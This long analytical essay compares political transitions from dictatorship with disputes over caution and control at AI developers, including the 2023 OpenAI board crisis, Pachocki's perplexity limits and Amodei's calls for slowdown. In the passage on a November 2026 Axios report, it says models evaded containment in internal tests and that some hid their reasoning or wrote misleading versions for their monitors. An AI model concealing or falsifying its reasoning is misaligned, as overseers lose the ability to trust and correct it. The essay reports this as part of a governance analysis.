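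Elisabeth Wood made a stronger version of the argument about El Salvador and South Africa in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000). She argued that business elites accepted a settlement only after years of insurgency and unrest had made the old order they backed unprofitable for them. If she is right, softliners may be a product of pressure from below, and counting splits gives them credit for what others did. José Napoleón Duarte, El Salvador's president in the 1980s, described the army's motives similarly in a memoir that Treisman quotes. He wrote that officers feared they could not defeat the guerrillas and saw that they would have to break with the oligarchy and work with politicians who could win popular support. This led to an election in 1984, but death squads continued to terrorize the opposition afterwards.

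Michael McFaul doubted that negotiation between evenly matched sides was the usual route to democracy in the former communist countries. In *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship* (2002), he argued that the stronger side imposed the regime it wanted, whether that was democrats building a democracy or old rulers building a new dictatorship. An even balance of power tended to produce long confrontations and unstable, partly democratic governments. Central Asia fits his account well, since former communists there kept power by winning uncompetitive elections. Poland and Hungary fit less easily because negotiation came first in both, although the Polish opposition soon proved far stronger than the ruling party had expected.

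McFaul's argument counts against relying mainly on an elite split to bring about shared power. A split may give outsiders an opportunity, but what they gain from it depends on how strong they already are.

### Schmitter's second thoughts

Schmitter still thinks that splits are central. In his *Reflections*, he strengthens the claim in one respect by arguing that autocrats have become better at putting down revolts but cannot prevent factions from forming in their own ranks. He also says that mass mobilization usually came after a transition had begun. His exceptions include Peru, South Korea, the Philippines, Czechoslovakia, South Africa and the Arab uprisings of 2011.

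This seems to contradict Treisman, who found popular mobilization before 75 to 84 per cent of democratizations. The two may differ because Schmitter counts from when members of the regime decide to open it, while Treisman looks at what came before the country became more democratic. Both can be right if insiders open the system a little, crowds gather and the rulers then concede elections. Schmitter also admits that the insiders who moved first often feared that larger protests would follow.

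Schmitter changed his mind more about the results. In *Veinticinco años, quince hallazgos* (2011), a Spanish translation of a 2010 essay, he recalls estimating in the late 1970s that two out of three attempts at democracy in Latin America since 1900 had failed. Later attempts went much better than he had expected, and he now thinks they were easier because they changed so little. But he counts only serious attempts and excludes countries where the old elite kept control and liberalized to avoid democracy, so his evidence can't show how often an opening stops at liberalization.

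Some openings went no further than liberalization. Writing shortly before the Arab uprisings, Schmitter noted that rulers in the Middle East and North Africa had begun to liberalize and then stopped without suffering for it. He had once treated liberalization as a stage that tended to lead to democracy, but came to consider it a less important influence on the outcome.

He is also less sure about pacts. They seem to have helped in the short and medium term, but they tend to preserve existing privileges and tempt party leaders to keep colluding after the danger has passed. He cites Venezuela, whose 1958 agreement is a classic pact, as an example of where this can lead.

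### What splits usually produce

None of these studies directly compares how often splits lead to each of the three outcomes. Replacing the leader is probably the most common. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik distinguishes a dictator's problem of controlling the population from his problem of getting on with the people he rules alongside. He calls the second problem "authoritarian power-sharing", meaning sharing among insiders. He found that insiders removed most of the dictators who lost office unconstitutionally after the Second World War, and that popular uprisings removed far fewer. The winners of a palace coup owe outsiders nothing, because a coup needs only a few people and no outside help.

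Liberalization is probably the next most common outcome. Rulers give up less by liberalizing than by sharing power, and they can reverse it if it goes badly. Power-sharing is likely to be the rarest outcome, and lists of transitions may still overstate how often it happens. Haggard and Kaufman point out that 21 of the 65 transitions on Cheibub's list between 1980 and 2000 had Polity scores below 6. In Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Romania, the army or the old incumbents kept disproportionate influence over how the new government distributed resources.

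This ranking is an inference, and splits that led to no transition could outnumber all three outcomes. A purge like the one in Beijing in 1989 leaves the leader in place and the system more closed, so lists of transitions omit it.

### Conditions for sharing power

Chile shows how a split can lead to shared power. General Augusto Pinochet ruled under a constitution that provided for a plebiscite on his rule, and in 1988 the opposition organized around it and won. According to other members of the junta, Pinochet demanded a state of emergency, but they blamed him for the defeat and refused. He spent the following years negotiating protections for the military, and parts of the old regime kept extensive influence after he left the presidency. Haggard and colleagues found the case so mixed that they left it out of their three-way classification.

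The opposition mattered because somebody had to win the vote and then take part in government. Schmitter agrees with Przeworski that no regime falls until there is an alternative to it. Outsiders also affect how much the rulers concede. Haggard and Kaufman observe that elites are more likely to control a transition when the threat from below is weak, and some gave up office because they expected to design the new institutions in their favor. So a split without organized outsiders can still produce an opening, but insiders will probably set its terms.

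Guarantees gave Chile's officers a reason to accept a civilian government. They also limited what the new government could do, which is Schmitter's complaint about pacts in general. Outsiders strong enough to impose their terms, as in McFaul's successful cases, may not need to offer guarantees, but some guarantee is hard to avoid when each side needs the other's consent.

Pinochet still had supporters after the plebiscite, but the junta's refusal kept him from cancelling the result. Mainwaring found that even successful transitions usually included coup threats, crackdowns and temporary setbacks. A transition can therefore succeed without converting or removing hardliners, but they must lack the means to undo the agreement until the new arrangement has its own defenders.

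Spain and Chile broadly met these conditions and China in 1989 did not, but the same cases suggested the conditions, so they are a poor test of them. None of these scholars was writing about AI companies either. Applying the conditions to them is an extrapolation, and it might take the form of four questions about any dispute inside an AI developer or a government agency:

1. **What changed?** After the dispute, is there an important decision that the leadership cannot make or reverse without the consent of someone outside? A new chief executive is a change of leader, and a new advisory council is liberalization.
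2. **Who was ready outside?** Was there a regulator, legislature, court, union or other body with the expertise and authority to take over a decision, and did the dissenting insiders bring it in?
3. **What did the people giving up control get in return?** Could the outsiders keep their promises, and did the promises still leave them with the final say over anything important?
4. **Could the hardliners undo it?** Who controlled the money, the computers, the staff and the power to dismiss people, and could they have reversed the result a few months later?

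## Who would count as softliners and hardliners at an AI developer

In Spain and China, most members of the ruling group got their power from the offices they held. At an AI developer, the ruling group includes employees with no formal authority and investors who have never worked there. The table below is an inference about how each group tends to behave.

| Group | What it tends to want | What it can withhold | Where it can go |
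|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Time and authority to fix problems before training or release | Test results, approval, their good name | Rival developers, evaluation groups, universities, government |
| Leading capability researchers | Computing power, hard problems, a say in how the company uses their work | Skills that few others have | Any rival, or a company of their own |
| Product staff | New models to sell, satisfied customers | Work that others could learn to do | Most of the software industry |
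| Executives | A place at the frontier and the final say | Information, budgets, computing power, jobs | A rival or a new company, often with colleagues |
| Directors | A sound company, and no breach of their legal duties | Votes, including votes to dismiss the chief executive | Back to their other careers |
| Investors | A return, sometimes influence | Capital for the next model | Another company's shares |

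Leading researchers who make AI models more capable probably have more power than their formal rank gives them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for them has pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. The investor may accept some openness only because it helps with recruiting. Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. They were describing their own influence, though, and OpenAI told her that it bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology.

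Many of a developer's safety staff may not belong to the ruling group, although outsiders would most readily call them softliners because their work is to test, align or limit the developer's own models. A company that loses them can still build its next model, unless a law, a customer or an internal rule requires their approval, whereas it will struggle to do so if it loses its best capability researchers. In that respect, safety staff resemble reform-minded officials in a ministry more than members of a junta, and their views matter most when someone the company can't easily replace shares them.

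Product staff have a reason to dislike delay, because they cannot sell an unreleased model. They count as hardliners only if they also object to outsiders having a say.

### Soft on what?

People at AI developers who want more caution may want different things. Some want to slow development by training or releasing models later than the company could. Some want stricter internal safety rules, such as tests that a model must pass before anyone uses it. Others accept outside oversight and would let auditors or officials inspect the company and report what they find. A few would give up some control by letting someone outside the company block a decision, even if its leadership objected.

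Only surrendering control is power-sharing. Outside oversight is liberalization, because outsiders gain a right to inspect while the company keeps the final decision. Slower development and stricter internal rules may not even be liberalization, because they can leave outsiders with no new rights, just as a junta that decides to arrest fewer people becomes less repressive without giving anyone outside it a right. Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, but its leaders chose the delay and could have ended it at any time.

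A person or company can hold almost any combination of the four positions. An employee might want a long slowdown but oppose an outside veto, perhaps because she thinks officials would misunderstand the models or want them for the military. Another might want rapid development under a government license. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, permanently gives up control of that model, but doing so doesn't slow the company's development or give anyone else a vote on its next model.

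Even careful writing about AI safety often doesn't address who controls AI development. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote as an individual while working at Anthropic, Carlsmith distinguishes restraint in building more capable systems from progress on safety techniques and from risk evaluation. A closed company could do all three well without giving anyone else a say in its decisions.

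### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which describes a dispute inside both companies. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the most powerful models they have built. Researchers have struggled to contain these models in internal tests, and some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

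Some sources think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. There is also a debate about whether the companies should keep future frontier models internal rather than release them to the public. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety.

Keeping the models internal would be a cautious approach to release, but it would also make the system more closed. The company would keep using its strongest models, possibly to build stronger ones, while outsiders would have fewer chances to learn what those models can do. An Anthropic spokesperson made part of this objection to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An employee who favors internal use purely out of concern for the public could therefore be a softliner about speed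 and a hardliner about control. Those who want to stop training aren't necessarily softliners about control either, since a leadership that stops training on its own authority can also restart it that way.

It's also unclear how far these people have broken with the leadership. Mills does not name them, and someone who talks anonymously to a reporter gives up much less than someone who resigns. The report may still work as a signal in Przeworski's sense, because an undecided employee who reads it learns that colleagues share her doubts, though not how many. It is good evidence that the debate is real but weak evidence about the size of either side, because some of the sources work outside the two companies and people who are content with the leadership have less reason to call a journalist. The people in the report mostly disagree about training and release, and an employee could hold any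 of their views without wanting a regulator to have a veto.

### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, certainly belongs to the ruling group. On 22 November 2026 he proposed that AI companies agree on limits to development and commit to not crossing them until they can understand and monitor their models better. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a text of N tokens,

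log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and at around 0.76 the models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76 the figure is 2.1.

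A limit based on perplexity would be easy to get around. Perplexity covers only pretraining, and companies that cut text into tokens differently will get different scores, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart, so a cap on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them. Pachocki also wants to use other measurements, but he did not specify a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Nobody knows who would verify compliance, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

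If the companies agreed anyway, but each could leave whenever it liked, they would have agreed only to slower development. If leaving required the others' consent, each company would have given its rivals a decision that it could not take back alone. This resembles Svolik's "authoritarian power-sharing", and people outside the companies would have no more say than before.

Two months earlier, Pachocki (2026) had gone further in *An Alien Mind*, calling for mandatory safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and warning against an extreme concentration of power. A developer that accepted such bars would be surrendering control, provided the enforcer could stop a training run. In June, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already asked for an international organization able to slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins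 Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

The September essay also explains that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their successors. Pachocki believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also says that he does not think a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers collectively, and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. These views are consistent, since someone can want all developers to slow down and still refuse to fall behind the others. But they make it hard to predict what he would do if there were no collective agreement.

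By the definition used for regimes, Pachocki is a softliner, but he does not seem to be part of a split. Altman praised the November proposal, and OpenAI published it although the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Microsoft soon published a score of its own. This opening is small but permanent, because the companies cannot take the figures back. It has given outsiders information but no vote. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also supports limits and shared standards, but leaves open who would enforce them.

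### A chief executive who asks for a slowdown

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in June 2026 for an agency able to block or withdraw unsafe models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He called for slower progress in September, and on 30 November he outlined a law under which the government could block unsafe models. He rejects a pause, so he is more of a hardliner on speed than the employees who want to stop training. He is also more of a softliner on control than those who would keep the strongest models in-house.

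He can be a softliner despite his rank, since Spain's king and prime minister were softliners too. It is harder to tell what he would concede. He may want to stay in charge, as most leaders who liberalized dictatorships did, and a leading company might lose little from a law that binds all its competitors.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, who thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November stated that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines."

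The prospectus is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies word such documents so that investors cannot later sue over a broken promise, and Anthropic did delay a model. The lobbying is stronger evidence because it concerns the power to block models, which is what Amodei says he would give up. He now opposes any broad override of state laws and says he will make legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock's proposed test seems fair. Someone should write the strong bill that Amodei describes, and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports the bill. Until a bill like that has a chance of passing, readers cannot tell from the essay whether its writer is a sincere softliner or a shrewd hardliner.

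If Amodei is sincere, the hardliners around him may be shareholders, rival executives or officials in Washington, where President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI. Observers would miss this division if they looked only for staff rebelling against a stubborn chief executive.

### Where companies differ from dictatorships

Unlike Zhao Ziyang, an AI researcher who falls out with her employer can find another job, so she risks less by joining a revolt. If a rival company will hire her after a failed revolt, joining one that fails might be worth 2 to her instead of the −10 in the earlier example. With the other payoffs unchanged, she would join once the chance of success passed 20 per cent, whereas the official in a dictatorship needed 64 per cent.

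Suppose she can also resign quietly beforehand, and that this is worth 3.5 to her whatever happens to the revolt. She stays loyal below about 8 per cent, resigns between 8 and 37.5 per cent, and joins only above 37.5 per cent. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organization "exit" and protesting within it "voice", and he worried that easy exit would weaken voice. Exit weakens voice in this example because the people who would have joined an uncertain revolt have already resigned.

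But the threat of exit can also strengthen voice when the people leaving are scarce. Amodei says, though he has an interest in saying so, that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice to help them get the job. Even if the method works, rivals change their practices but still hold the power to decide.

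AI developers also differ from juntas because they compete with each other for customers and researchers, and a company that opens up alone may lose both to one that doesn't. This pressure favors hardliners, but it also gives cautious executives a selfish reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down, however, may break antitrust law. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) offer advice on this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Softliners at different companies may therefore need the state's help to make a deal with each other.

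A legislature can take a decision away from a company without the company's consent, so outsiders don't strictly need a pact or a softliner. This is probably the most serious objection to the comparison with political transitions. The best reply is that lawmakers still need insiders to tell them what the models can do and which rules would work, and that companies lobby harder when they are united. Divisions at a developer may then matter mainly because they give outsiders information and allies.

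AI executives also have no soldiers, so they can dismiss people and cut off their computer access but cannot imprison them. That should make an opening easier, at least for now. But while even dictators have needed soldiers who would obey, AI companies may come to need fewer people. Pachocki warns that a few people operating a large computer could soon do what now takes thousands of experts. If this includes AI research, executives could carry on without most of their researchers, and the leverage that Curi describes would be temporary.

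Finally, Spain had opposition parties ready to enter parliament, but no comparable organization is waiting to help run an AI company. Outside opposition has grown, though. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that protesters have gathered at Anthropic and others are suing AI companies. The Democrats also made large gains in the November midterm elections. Supporters of a ban look a little like O'Donnell's maximalists, and people who would settle for audits and licenses look like his moderates. The comparison is loose because maximalists usually hoped to govern, whereas Casar wants a prohibition. But as in Beijing in 1989, nobody in the opposition can promise that the others will accept a bargain.

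### Founding a rival

Senior people at an AI developer can also leave and start another one, and Anthropic is the leading case. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to Amodei, says he "broke off from OpenAI". He and his co-founders built a company that now competes with OpenAI.

Amodei has since explained why a safety-minded company should build frontier models. In testimony to the US Senate, Amodei (2023) argued that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop those protections and to warn others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a middle way between not building the technology and building it recklessly, in which companies compete on safety. These arguments for having such a company don't establish what he and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about when he left.

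Whatever their reasons, the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic created a second center of power. The nearest political equivalent would be a province that secedes from a dictatorship and sets up a somewhat less harsh one. OpenAI's leaders still controlled every decision they had controlled before and no longer had to argue with the people who had left. Anthropic's leaders gained the final decision over a new set of models. Customers could choose between two suppliers and researchers between two employers, but no regulator, court or member of the public gained a veto at either company.

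A rival can still help indirectly by giving dissatisfied employees somewhere to go, which makes their threats to leave more credible, and by making a cautious practice look commercially possible. OpenAI's call in June for an international organization came a week after a similar statement from Anthropic, though the timing does not prove that one caused the other. But Zvi argues that by racing toward superintelligence, Anthropic also induces other companies to race. Nobody can observe which effect is larger, because that depends on what OpenAI and the others would have built if Anthropic had never existed.

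Founding a rival also makes a later agreement harder. While the two sides worked for one company, its leaders could have settled the pace of development in a meeting. Now they would need a contract between competitors, which could raise antitrust issues, or an act of Congress. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, but Mills found much the same dispute at both companies. Anthropic employees who think their executives are moving too fast now have to decide whether to stay quiet, dissent openly or leave.

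## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By Wednesday he was back in charge, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats.

Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Most of the central figures testified, in depositions or at the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle who was right in 2023. The testimony is more reliable than anonymous briefings because lying under oath is a crime. But the witnesses were describing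 events from years earlier, and most had money or a reputation at stake.

### The board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people's mental abilities, benefits all humanity. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

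Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to OpenAI (2023), the independent directors held no equity in the company.

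Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote against themselves, so the other four directors all had to agree. Three more directors had left not long before; had they stayed, a majority would have required five votes. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, which the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam."

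The tipping model fits this vote well. Once three directors had agreed, the fourth would decide the result, so she only had to prefer a board without Altman (W) to the status quo (S). She didn't need to guess what anyone else would do, whereas one employee among 770 could not decide the result alone and would have to.

The four prepared in secret. Toner testified that Sutskever started the process by confiding his worries to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever had also been discussing Altman's removal with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against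 each other. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent it only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to end them. Sutskever also wrote a second memo, about Brockman.

### From Friday to Wednesday

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November to remove Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the reporter Keach Hagey's account. Altman learned of it on a video call at about noon Pacific time on Friday. In its public statement, the board gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and no examples. It named Murati interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep his job. He resigned within hours, so trial coverage that describes him as fired is mistaken.

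SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, then the director of research. Pachocki is now chief scientist and wants common limits on AI development, but in 2023 he sided with his chief executive against the board. This is another reason not to assume that people who want outside limits will back whoever challenges the leadership.

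Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he was taken by surprise and could not get clear answers from the directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. By Saturday his lawyers had drawn up papers for a new company to employ Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella wanted to keep the group together and feared that they would otherwise start their own company or join a competitor.

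That weekend, the board considered rescuing OpenAI through a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other. On a call with the directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had co-founded Anthropic with him, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was very unhappy about the plan, but the other directors were much more supportive. The press reported at the time that Dario Amodei had turned the board down.

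OpenAI's executives also demanded an explanation. In Hagey's account, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Sutskever described a meeting where executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied, in substance, that it would be consistent. Sutskever disagreed with her at the time, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

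On Sunday, Altman and Brockman reportedly went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, whose screenshots had filled the memo, now wanted to rehire both men. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they were resigning. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would run its new AI unit.

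In the staff letter, which became public on Monday, employees accused the directors of lacking competence, judgment and care for OpenAI's mission, and complained that the board had still not explained its decision. They said they might leave for Microsoft's new unit unless the directors resigned, and that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) reported about 650 signatures, then updated the figure to 730, and a later count reached 745. The signatories included Murati, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and co-founder John Schulman.

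Sutskever signed too, three days after he had helped remove Altman. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote in a post quoted in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. At trial he said that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed. He also said that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and had not known of Microsoft's plan at first.

Only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still stood by the decision in public. Shear, their new chief executive, had promised an investigation within 30 days, but he threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the time. Nadella had told interviewers on Monday that OpenAI's governance had to change.

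Accounts date the settlement to 21 or 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, replaced Sutskever, McCauley and Toner. The outgoing directors got something in return. As the Columbia Journalism Review noted, neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat, and the new board agreed to investigate the firing.

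### What came out later

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale for the investigation. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the conclusion that Altman's behavior "did not mandate removal." This wording leaves open whether the old board was entitled to remove him, since a board can dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. According to The New Yorker, OpenAI released no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. Sutskever testified that the lawyers had interviewed him but that he was too removed from the review to judge it.

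The evidence on the main accusations is uneven.

| Accusation against Altman | Who made it | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| He told executives conflicting things and set them against each other | Sutskever and Murati, under oath | Altman, also under oath, rejected the description of him as dishonest |
| He misrepresented a colleague's opinion on a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo | Sutskever's memo, relying on Murati | Sutskever testified that he doesn't know whether the model went through the review |
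| He told the board that a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Hagey, from insiders' accounts | How far documents support the insiders |
| He owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, to the directors' surprise | Hagey, from insiders' accounts | Altman said he did not benefit from the fund |

Murati's testimony supports the core of the memo. She was concerned that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another," and she called him deceptive at times, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and doubts about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them. Altman testified that he was "not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according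 to California Insider.

Questioning by OpenAI's lawyer exposed weaknesses in the board's preparation more than in its conclusion. She asked Sutskever about several executives he had named in the memo, and he had spoken to none of them. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He based one passage, about Altman's departure from an earlier job, on Murati's account of what Lightcap had told her, and never checked it with Lightcap. Sutskever still believes the concerns were real, but says he has learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

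Sutskever had his own financial interests. At trial he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But his testimony embarrassed both sides, which is some reason to trust it.

### The price of signing

Altman's opponents broke with the leadership when they voted to remove him. They then became the leadership, so an employee who signed the letter was breaking with them. Her revolt would succeed if the board gave in. With the illustrative payoffs from the earlier example (W = 6, L = −2, S = 4 and F = −10), she would sign if she thought the chance of success was above 0.64.

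Microsoft's offer raised F, the value of having joined a revolt that fails. If the board held out, a signatory could move to Microsoft and keep working with Altman and most of her colleagues. Suppose this is worth 3, almost as much as her old job. She now risks only 1 point by signing, and if the revolt succeeds, she still gets 8 points more than someone who stayed out. The threshold drops to 1/(1 + 8), or 0.11. By Monday, with most senior executives on the letter and the largest investor offering jobs, few people can have thought the revolt had less than a one-in-nine chance of success.

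This comparison exaggerates the effect of Microsoft's offer, because an AI researcher who could find another job never faced a payoff near −10. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI, according to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023). If such a job was worth 2, as before, her threshold was already 0.20. But moving to Salesforce would not have kept the team together, and she might have lost the chance to sell her OpenAI shares. If that lowered F to −2, her threshold was 0.43. Microsoft's offer therefore probably made a large difference to people with valuable shares and a small one to everybody else.

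Each new signature made success more likely and also lowered the value of staying. S is 4 only if there is still a company to work for. An employee who expected nine-tenths of her colleagues to leave might put S at 0, below the 3 she could get at Microsoft. Signing is then better for her whether or not the board gives way, so she no longer needs to estimate the odds that it will.

The count climbed fast, as in the crowds of 1989, but these people planned their next steps together in private group chats and video calls, according to the New York Times report, rather than only watching who moved first. A signature was only a threat to leave, so some people may have signed without intending to go, and hardly any employer could punish 700 people at once.

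For this reason, Microsoft's offer may have mattered more to the directors than to the staff. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his return. Her testimony is the best evidence of Microsoft's importance because she was one of the people who had to decide whether to believe the threat. The payoffs in the formula, by contrast, are invented, and anyone choosing them today already knows the outcome.

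### No offer for the board's supporters

An employee who thought the directors were right had no comparable protection. If she refused to sign and Altman returned, she would work for a man she had declined to support. Only about 25 names were missing from the final letter, so colleagues could easily work out who had refused. Toner later said, though not under oath, that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't back Altman.

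Microsoft's offer covered all OpenAI employees, but it meant working under Altman, so it was of little use to an employee who worried about having opposed him. An offer to protect such employees would have had to come from someone who wanted the board to win and could pay hundreds of people. The independent directors had no equity, and the company's money came largely from investors who wanted Altman back. Shear had just arrived and could not promise to still be there in a week.

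Only Anthropic might have filled this role, because a merger would have given the board new leaders and researchers to run OpenAI. The talks ended too quickly for anybody outside to rely on them. The directors had also kept their plan secret from the staff, so they had not found out who supported them. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, were reportedly phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup." McCauley testified under oath that the directors heard reports of these calls, but her testimony is only hearsay about the calls themselves.

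A credible guarantee for people who stayed loyal would have raised L. An increase from −2 to 4 would have made refusing to sign safe whoever won, and would have raised the threshold with Microsoft's offer in place from 0.11 to 0.33. That might have kept some doubters from signing the letter, but it would not have stopped anyone who already thought Altman was likely to return.

### Why the board acted

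Many observers at the time saw the crisis as a dispute over how quickly to develop AI. In the Columbia Journalism Review's summary of the reporting, Toner wanted to develop it slowly, while Altman wanted to raise money and accelerate. The two had also quarrelled over an academic paper she co-wrote, which he thought was too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic. On this reading, the directors were softliners, and the staff defeated them out of loyalty to Altman.

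Some later evidence supports the part about safety. Two of the accusations in Hagey's account and Sutskever's memo concern safety reviews, and Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AGI. McCauley worried that the nonprofit was losing meaningful oversight of the business just as the stakes were about to rise.

But the directors mostly described a problem of trust. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to the board's oversight. Shear said in 2023 that the board had not fired Altman over a specific dispute about safety. Sutskever's position also doesn't fit well with a split into two camps over safety. He had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish her paper while on the board, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave it, but a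 few weeks later he voted with her to fire Altman.

The crisis was slightly more than a personnel dispute, because a board cannot supervise a chief executive it cannot believe. The directors were trying to enforce a check that already existed on paper, which is different from opening the company to outsiders. Nothing in the testimony suggests that they planned to bring in a regulator or a court, or to give the public a say. They did talk to one outside organization, Anthropic, but it would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and control would have passed from one set of AI executives to another. Sutskever seems to have been trying to replace a leader. In his deposition, he compared choosing who will be in charge of AGI to "choosing between different politicians."

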